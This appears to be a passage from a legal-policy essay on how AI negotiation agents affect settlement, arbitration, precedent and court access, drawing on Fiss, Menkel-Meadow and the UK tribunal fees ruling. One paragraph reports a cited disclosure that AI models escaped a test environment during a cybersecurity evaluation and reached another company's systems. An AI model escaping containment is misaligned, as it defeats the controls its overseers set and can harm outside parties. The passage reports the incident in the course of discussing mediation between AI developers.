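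Erbsen's main objection in Jotwell is that fewer cases need not mean less innovation. Courts need enough cases to keep the rules up to date, and nobody knows how many that is. Erbsen expects the law to develop more slowly rather than freeze, because many disputes arise between people who have no contract, some contracts have no valid arbitration clause, and government agencies can still sue. The risk is greatest for claims that arise only between parties to a contract, when one of them can insist on arbitration. If half the claims of some type arise between people with no contract, courts will continue to hear those.

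Erbsen also suggests that courts could develop the law when they review arbitrators' awards. This seems less promising, because American courts rarely check whether an arbitrator got the law right. The Quebec court that annulled the award with invented authorities made useful law about how arbitrators must behave, but it left open whether the 90-day notice clause was valid.

Some disputes may disappear rather than move to another forum. *Diffusing Disputes* (2015) points out that companies have put arbitration clauses in a vast number of contracts, but relatively few arbitrations have followed. Glover (2024), in *Disappearing Claims and the Erosion of Substantive Law*, argues that by making claims disappear, the Supreme Court's arbitration rulings undermine the law that gave people their rights. If a company faces neither a lawsuit nor an arbitration when it breaks a rule, the rule has little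 practical effect.

AI negotiation agents could help individuals without producing any more precedent. An agent might recover $80 for a customer who would never have started an arbitration, and the company would pay something for breaking the rule. But if the company breaks the rule only because the law is unclear, a thousand more of these settlements will not clarify the law.

None of this work counts how many legal questions courts answered in a field before and after arbitration clauses spread through it. Comparing that count with one from a field where contracts are rare would be the best test of Gilles's claim. For now, the evidence supports a real risk of slower legal change in a few fields, but not the claim that law has ended in them.

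### Paying for the missing rulings

Governments already subsidise precedent by paying judges and running the courts. Landes and Posner considered adding royalties for litigants whose cases later courts cite, or a tax on arbitration. Royalties would not help the tenant much. If each citation earned her $100 and courts cited her case 20 times, she would receive $2,000 over many years, but the appeal would cost her $15,000 now. A tax on arbitration would fall equally on disputes about unclear law and disputes about who damaged a carpet.

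They favoured a general subsidy partly because it is hard to tell in advance which case will produce an important precedent. AI may make that easier. A system that reads thousands of claims could find recurring legal questions, and a public fund could then pay for one good test case on each. In the deposit example, spending $30,000 on both sides' lawyers would be cheap for a rule that saves the city $200,000 a year.

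But the test case may settle before a court rules. The landlord could offer the tenant $5,000 for her $900 claim, and the fund could hardly expect her to refuse. A public body that sues in its own name avoids this problem because it has no personal claim for the other side to buy. In 2020 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, took eight of them to court over whether common policy wordings covered businesses that had to close in the pandemic. The Supreme Court's ruling the following January guided many other claims. But officials choose which cases to bring, and a government that dislikes a law can decline to enforce it, as happened when American agencies dropped consumer and civil rights cases in 2025.

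A cheaper method is to send only the legal question to a court. The arbitrator or online tribunal would record the agreed facts, ask the court who must prove the cause of a stain, and decide the rest of the dispute itself. The court would hear one legal argument and no witnesses. American federal courts already do something similar when they ask a state's highest court about an unclear point of state law. England's Arbitration Act lets a court answer a question of law during an arbitration, but only if the parties agree or the arbitrator gives permission. The parties can also rule this out in advance, and a company that benefits from an unclear clause will do so. For this method to work in consumer disputes, the law would have to let the arbitrator refer a recurring question over the company's objection, and the public would have to pay, because the customer has no more reason to fund a precedent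 this way than through a lawsuit.

Of the remedies, publishing arbitration awards is the easiest to introduce but comes least close to creating precedent. Gilles notes that arbitrators have little reason to write for the public, since the parties who hire them value privacy and speed. Courts could refuse to enforce awards that lack published reasons, but American courts have not done so. Publication would help one-shot players most, because an insurer already knows how its own arbitrations ended. But later arbitrators would not have to follow published awards, and disputes that customers never bring produce no awards to publish.

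Published arbitration awards would be more valuable for showing where courts are needed. If 500 awards interpreted the same clause and arbitrators split evenly on its meaning, a regulator would know which question to bring to court and would have 500 sets of facts from which to choose a clear test case.

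## Public reasons and the case against settlement

A regulator that takes an unclear clause to court may win a rule for future customers, but customers who have already settled still won't know whether the company wronged them. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, objected to settlement partly on that ground in *Against Settlement* (1984). He was answering judges and university leaders who wanted more mediation and fewer lawsuits. He thought they pictured every lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours who turn to a stranger for help. He compared settlement to plea bargaining, in which a criminal defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. He thought courts should neither encourage nor praise settlement, but he did not want to force anyone to go to trial.

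His objections concern money, consent, later supervision by a court, and justice. AI agents weaken some of them and strengthen others.

### Unequal resources

Fiss argued that a settlement reflects how much money each side has as well as how strong the claim is. A poor claimant may lack the information to predict what a court would do, or may need the money at once. She may also be unable to pay for a trial, including the extra work her opponent can create by demanding documents.

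Suppose a worker's injury claim would bring $20,000 on average at trial, and the trial would cost her $6,000. An employer who knows this can offer $14,000, so she bears the cost of a trial that never takes place. If an AI agent cut her costs to $2,000, she could hold out for $18,000. The agent could also estimate the claim's value for her, although companies still hold the best settlement data. But she may still accept $10,000 if she needs the money to avoid eviction on Friday. AI therefore weakens this objection mainly when claimants lack legal help rather than cash.

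Fiss admitted that wealth also distorts court judgments. He relied on the judge to reduce this distortion by asking questions, calling witnesses and inviting outside groups to take part. He expected these steps to help only a little, but settlement talks have no judge to take them.

Menkel-Meadow (1995), in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, doubts that many litigants ever meet such a judge. In her view, private money often determines how well each side presents its case in court, and a good mediator may do more to correct an imbalance. The recent American federal figures support her first point, since people without lawyers hardly ever win. Two AI agents bargaining on their own have neither a judge nor a mediator to correct an imbalance between the parties.

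### Who agreed to the deal

Unlike a judgment, which gets its authority from the law, a settlement gets its authority from consent, and Fiss doubted that the people bound by a settlement had always consented to it. A lawyer or an insurer may settle a case in its own interest. A chief executive may settle to hide his own mismanagement from shareholders who would benefit from knowing about it. Governments also change their positions. The US Justice Department negotiated a settlement of a race discrimination case in Birmingham, Alabama, which a court approved in 1981. In 1984 the department announced that it would support white employees who were challenging the resulting policy.

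An AI agent is another representative acting for the claimant, who may have set its limits in a two-minute conversation. This strengthens Fiss's objection in individual disputes, unless the claimant approves the final terms herself.

Agents could weaken Fiss's objection about consent in large groups. Fiss pointed out that the person who represents a class of claimants is usually self-appointed, and that few members respond to a notice about the case. Agents could ask 200,000 buyers of a faulty kettle whether they would prefer $12 or a repair, and give the judge the answers. Those answers would be much better evidence of consent than silence, though they would fall short of the unanimity that Fiss thought true group consent requires.

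A judge who has to approve a class settlement usually compares it with the judgment the case might have produced. Fiss found this odd, because no court has held the trial and both sides now want the judge to approve their deal. A forecasting system could make the comparison more precise, but it would depend on evidence from the same two sides, so the judge would need an independent lawyer or expert to argue against the deal.

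### Deals that need a court later

Some cases, such as custody disputes and school desegregation suits, often continue for years after the court's first order. If the parties settle such a case, the judge may turn their terms into an order called a consent decree. When one side later asks to change the decree, the judge has no findings about the original problem. Fiss's example is a decree that governed American meatpackers for almost half a century. In 1960 a judge had to reconstruct the danger the industry had posed in 1920 to decide whether that danger had passed. Fiss added that courts hesitate to punish officials for breaking what looks like a private bargain.

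AI can monitor compliance with a settlement, but it can't supply the findings a court would have made at trial. Suppose a landlord settles a suit over damp in 200 flats by promising to keep the humidity below a certain level. Software could read sensors every hour and report any breach. Five years later the landlord asks to end the settlement because he has installed new windows. The judge would have five years of readings but no finding on what caused the damp or whether it made anyone ill. The agents' stored messages would show only what each side had been willing to accept.

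This objection hardly matters for a $900 deposit, which the landlord pays once. It matters more for promises about future conduct, which Krier and others expect agents to negotiate in large numbers.

### Peace without justice

Fiss's broadest objection is that judges do more than end quarrels. They are public officials whose job is to "explicate and give force to the values embodied in authoritative texts", such as constitutions and statutes. They can do this only if somebody brings a case and argues it. Settling a school segregation suit might bring peace without racial equality.

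AI agents strengthen this objection in cases that affect many people. Suppose an agent gets a worker twice her lost pay in return for dropping her demand that the employer change a discriminatory promotion rule. She may be right to accept, but her colleagues still work under the rule. An agent that serves her loyally has no reason to consider their interests.

Fiss rejected sorting cases by subject, such as settling car accidents and trying discrimination cases, because the subject does not show whether one side is much poorer, whether the court will have to return to the case, or whether the law needs interpreting. AI could flag some of these features from the case files, but the parties could still settle.

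Menkel-Meadow, who defends settlement, also thinks nobody can write good sorting rules in advance. After two months of mediating car accident cases in Los Angeles, she reported that even these cases raised public questions. Insurers were cracking down on alleged fraud, and lawyers argued about how a jury's racial composition would affect an award. She wrote that the experience had moved her closer to Fiss.

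The philosopher David Luban took a more moderate position in *Settlements and the Erosion of the Public Realm* (1995). As Menkel-Meadow summarises it, Luban accepts that courts cannot try every case and that too many precedents can contradict one another. He is more concerned that settlement takes arguments about justice, and the facts behind them, out of public view. He would tolerate settlements that stay open to the public. He relies on Kant's claim that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it cannot be made public.

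Most bargains between AI agents would fail Luban's standard because the agents negotiate in private. The same software could summarize the dispute, with the names removed, at almost no cost, but that would not give either side a reason to want disclosure.

### What courts do for people who never sue

In July 2013 the British government began charging for employment tribunal claims, which had been free. Taking a simple claim to a hearing cost £390, and a more complex one, such as a discrimination claim, cost £1,200. The government wanted users to pay more of the tribunals' costs. It also hoped to deter weak claims and encourage early settlement.

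The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled them unlawful. Its judgment records a lasting 66 to 70 percent fall in claims. The Ministry of Justice's own review attributed only about 8 percentage points of that fall to the improving economy. The fees did not filter out weak cases, since a smaller share of claims succeeded than before.

Settlements did not replace the missing claims. Before the fees, 33 percent of claims settled through Acas, the public conciliation service. The share dropped to 8 percent in 2014/15 and recovered to 31 percent the next year. By then, workers brought about 32 claims for every 100 they had brought before the fees, so the number settled fell from 33 to about 10. Some disputes may have settled before anyone filed a claim, but the government's figures for disputes that ended early also counted people who gave up. Some employers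 also reportedly delayed negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

This is what the settlement model predicts when suing becomes too expensive for a threat to be credible. AI makes suing cheaper, so it could bring back some of these claims and settlements. The British experience is also a warning to courts that might raise their fees in response to a flood of AI-written claims, as Arbel feared.

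The government had assumed that tribunal cases benefit only the people who take part in them and those who provide the service. The Supreme Court rejected this, pointing to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case that required producers to take care over consumers' safety. The government's own written argument cited more than 60 earlier cases, each of which somebody had taken to court.

The court also saw a public benefit in cases that set no precedent. Employers have more reason to respect employment rights when they know workers can enforce them. Negotiation and mediation are fair only if both sides know a just court is available when talks fail. Otherwise, the court wrote, "the party in the stronger bargaining position will always prevail".

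Ford, in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*, stresses how much this matters in a country that relies on individual claimants to enforce employment rights. If they stop suing, no official automatically takes their place. The judgment is less critical of settlement than Fiss is, and describes it as often desirable. On this reasoning, a fall in the number of judgments does limited harm as long as people can still get one. AI bargaining becomes much more dangerous if governments treat it as a reason to close courts or make them expensive.

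### The case for letting people settle

Menkel-Meadow accuses settlement's critics of "litigation romanticism", meaning that they compare real settlements with ideal courts. She argues that the people who have to live with the result have a strong claim to choose it, and that Fiss and Luban give this claim too little weight. A court usually awards money or nothing, while the parties can agree on an apology, a repair or a new contract. She mentions joint custody, which began as a compromise between divorcing parents before legislatures wrote it into law. Private bargains can therefore show lawmakers where the law doesn't meet people's needs.

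She also denies that splitting the difference is unprincipled. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that the tenant caused all $900 of the damage or none of it. A court that picks one side will be wrong by $900 half the time, while a $450 settlement will always be wrong by $450. The average error is the same, but with the settlement neither side risks a $900 error.

AI agents could help people find more of the trades that Menkel-Meadow values, but they could also remove the chance to be heard, which she values too. She served as an arbitrator for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. In private hearings, the women could tell their stories directly to a representative of the defendant. When two agents settle a dispute in eight seconds, nobody gets that chance. An agent that asks its user only for a minimum sum will also never learn that the user wants an apology.

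In *Three Things To Be Against ("Settlement" Not Included)*, Moffitt (2009) declines to choose between litigation and settlement because each depends on the other. Courts clarify the rules that people bargain over and enforce the deals they make. Court procedure, in turn, assumes that the parties will discuss settlement at almost every stage. Moffitt would oppose any process that consistently mishandles unequal power, lets representatives serve themselves or denies people meaningful access to a court.

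These standards are more useful for judging AI agents than a general verdict on settlement. A free AI agent that explains an offer, asks its user to approve it and can help her file a claim could meet all of them. An insurer's agent that presses an injured customer to sign away her rights that night would fail at least the first two.

In *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff and Klonoff reply to Fiss that settlement can itself have public value. The argument is strongest when thousands of people have similar injuries. In the 1990s, lawyers negotiated a settlement for people exposed to asbestos by about 20 companies. Menkel-Meadow argued that without it, some of them would have died during the years they waited for a trial. A later judgment would have done those claimants little good, even if the judge had explained it well.

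But that settlement also shows why Fiss worried about consent. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused to let it proceed as a class action. People who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while healthy people who had been exposed needed money to remain for later, so the same representatives could not properly represent both groups. An AI agent for each claimant could reveal such a conflict earlier, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

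The best reply to Fiss today is that most people with a legal problem get neither a judgment nor a settlement. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with more than 90 percent of their substantial civil problems. People who file a claim may still get neither. Judges dismissed most of the self-represented cases that Shah and Levy saw end quickly. If a tenant would otherwise have given up, a $400 AI-negotiated settlement takes nothing away from public justice, because no court was going to hear her case. Fiss's objections are stronger when the settlement replaces a trial that would have taken place.

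### What confidential settlements can hide

In 1998 two assistants of the film producer Harvey Weinstein signed a confidential settlement after one of them accused him of attempted rape, which he denied. They negotiated promises that he would have therapy and that his company would handle complaints better, terms a court might not have ordered. But the settlement barred the women from speaking publicly about what had happened, so outsiders could not check whether he kept the promises. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that he had reached at least eight settlements with women over nearly three decades. In 2022 a Los Angeles jury convicted him of a rape he committed in 2013, fifteen years after the settlement with the assistants.

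Nobody can know whether publicity in 1998 would have prevented that crime. Still, each settlement withheld a warning from the women who worked with him later, and they had no say in the deal.

Several laws now limit such terms:

- California has since 2019 barred settlements from hiding the facts of many sexual harassment and assault claims once the claimant has filed a lawsuit or an official complaint. It later extended the rule to other workplace harassment and discrimination. The parties may keep the amount secret, and the claimant may ask to conceal her identity.
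- The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents courts from enforcing some secrecy clauses in sexual harassment and assault cases, but only clauses that people signed before the dispute arose. It does not cover a settlement like the one in 1998.
- Florida's 1990 law prohibits agreements that conceal a public hazard, such as a dangerous product. Texas limits when a court may seal its records.

If AI agents settle a harassment claim before anyone files it, the California rule on settlements may not apply. The agents can also add a secrecy clause to every deal at no cost. A legislature could respond by applying the same limits to settlements reached before filing.

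Menkel-Meadow gives good reasons not to ban secrecy altogether. Many people who complain of harassment want privacy, and some might never come forward without it. If courts published every settlement, parties could take their disputes to private providers. California addresses much of this concern by letting the claimant hide her name without letting the employer hide what it did.

A company that runs agents for thousands of claimants might notice a danger that no single claimant could see. If 40 of its users settle claims about the same car's brakes, it could alert a safety regulator without naming them. The law would have to permit that report even when the settlements are confidential. Otherwise, the agents could help the manufacturer settle all 40 claims without fixing the brakes.

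Confidentiality may also keep AI developers from learning about one another's accidents. In *AI-on-AI Incidents* (2026), JAMS, a private company that provides mediators, proposes mediation for cases in which one organisation's AI system harms another's. Its example is OpenAI's disclosure that models had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. JAMS suggests joint sessions with neutral experts, who would establish an account of the incident that both companies trust. The companies could then agree on safer tests and on how to notify each other next time.

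JAMS takes seriously the objection that the rest of the industry would learn nothing. It concedes that mediation cannot replace an independent investigation, legally required reports to regulators or the rights of other people affected. But it also counts as an advantage that companies can share technical details off the public record, which leaves much of the objection unanswered. The companies could mediate who pays and still publish what went wrong, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A regulator may have to require this, because a company worried about lawsuits or its reputation has reason to say as little as possible.

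### Reasons, forecasts and bargains

When software recommends that the tenant accept $580 for her $900 claim, it may have any of several grounds. The law may entitle her to no more. Judges may seldom award more, whatever the law is. Or the landlord may refuse to pay more. A chatbot can describe each of these as a "reason" to settle, but they are very different:

| | A court's justification | A forecast of the court | A bargain |
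|---|---|---|---|
| What it tells the tenant | Why the law does or does not give her the money | How likely she is to win | What the landlord will pay to end the dispute |
| What would show that it is bad | A mistake about the facts or the law | Results that differ from the predictions | Fraud, improper pressure or no real consent |
| Who else can use it | People with similar cases | People going to similar courts | Normally nobody |

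A forecast can be accurate even if it predicts an injustice. Suppose the judges in one town wrongly make tenants prove that they did not cause a stain, and tenants therefore win only 20 percent of the cases they should win. A system that gives a tenant with such a case a 20 percent chance of winning is correct, and she may be wise to settle for little. But the forecast is no reason to think that she owes the landlord anything. If judges then used the system to decide cases, their old mistake would become the basis for new decisions.

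A bargain needs less justification than a judgment because the parties chose it. The tenant may accept $580 because she needs it for her next deposit, and she doesn't have to give a legal reason. A court can't use her need as a ground for awarding the next tenant $580.

The wording of an explanation does not show whether the result was actually based on it. A language model can write a fluent legal argument for a number that came from patterns in past settlements. One test is to refute the argument and see whether the result changes. If the tenant proves that the landlord's photograph shows a different flat, a judge who relied on the photograph has to find another ground or change the decision, and an appeal court can insist on this. A settlement program might repeat its offer with a new explanation, because the landlord's limit has not changed.

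Human judges don't always pass this test, since some reach a conclusion by instinct and look for reasons afterwards. But they have to publish those reasons, face appeals and explain themselves if they decide the next similar case differently. AI-drafted text can serve as a court's reasons if a judge checks it, agrees with it and would change the result if it proved wrong. The Quebec arbitrator who cited invented authorities had not done that checking.

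A claimant's agent should tell her whether its advice rests on the law, a prediction of the outcome in court, or the most the other side will pay. If it tells her only that $580 is "fair", she may mistake the landlord's best offer for what the law entitles her to.

### AI in the public courts

Faster adjudication would remove one of the main practical arguments for settlement. Suppose a court has 10,000 hours of judges' time a year and spends four hours on each case it decides, so it can decide 2,500 of the 5,000 cases filed. If AI cut the time per case to two and a half hours, the court could decide 4,000. But if AI also raised filings to 7,500, the share decided would rise only from 50 to 53 percent. The public would get 1,500 more decisions, but the number of cases left undecided would also rise, from 2,500 to 3,500.

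Judges have begun to use AI, with mixed results. In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents in a procedural dispute, and said he had checked the summaries and made the decision himself. That year two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew error-filled decisions after an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools. Both said their courts had released drafts before the usual checks.

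Koenecke and colleagues separate legal tasks, such as finding cases or summarising a file, from legal judgments, such as deciding who is liable. A judge can check a summary against the file, but a system making a judgment may weigh conflicting evidence or values in a way that is hard to check. Koenecke and colleagues warn that judges who delegate tasks may lose skill or rely too much on the tool, and that delegating judgments could undermine deliberation. The division is not clear-cut, because they count drafting an opinion as a task, while the Quebec court treated writing reasons as part of deciding.

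Courts also have practical problems with data. Many files are poor scans that software misreads, and a system may rely on an overruled case if nobody has recorded the overruling. If past judges were biased against some defendants, a system trained on their rulings may repeat the bias, and its results can then enter the next system's training data. Judges who upload confidential files to a commercial service may not know what the company does with them.

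Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, propose that the judiciary run its own secure system for testing the most advanced AI models. They think judges now have only unsatisfactory options. They begin with an experiment by the lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. Unikowsky thought it would make an above-average advocate, although it sometimes missed the point of a question.

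A model that answers a judge's questions well may not decide cases well, so courts need their own tests. Judges could test models on old cases in a system the courts controlled, much as researchers could test an AI arbitrator, without giving a company access to live files. They could measure how often a summary left out important evidence. If the courts published the results, litigants would also know how far to trust the tools. Courts would still need rules on which decisions a judge may delegate, such as Quebec's guidelines and India's draft, which keep human judges in charge.

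Within those limits, a court could use AI to translate a tenant's evidence, organise the file and draft a plain explanation of the judge's ruling. British Columbia's tribunal already publishes decisions made by people on small online claims, so low cost and public reasons can go together. A government would have to use the time AI saves to hear more people. If it cut the number of judges instead, the tenant would get a shorter hearing or none.
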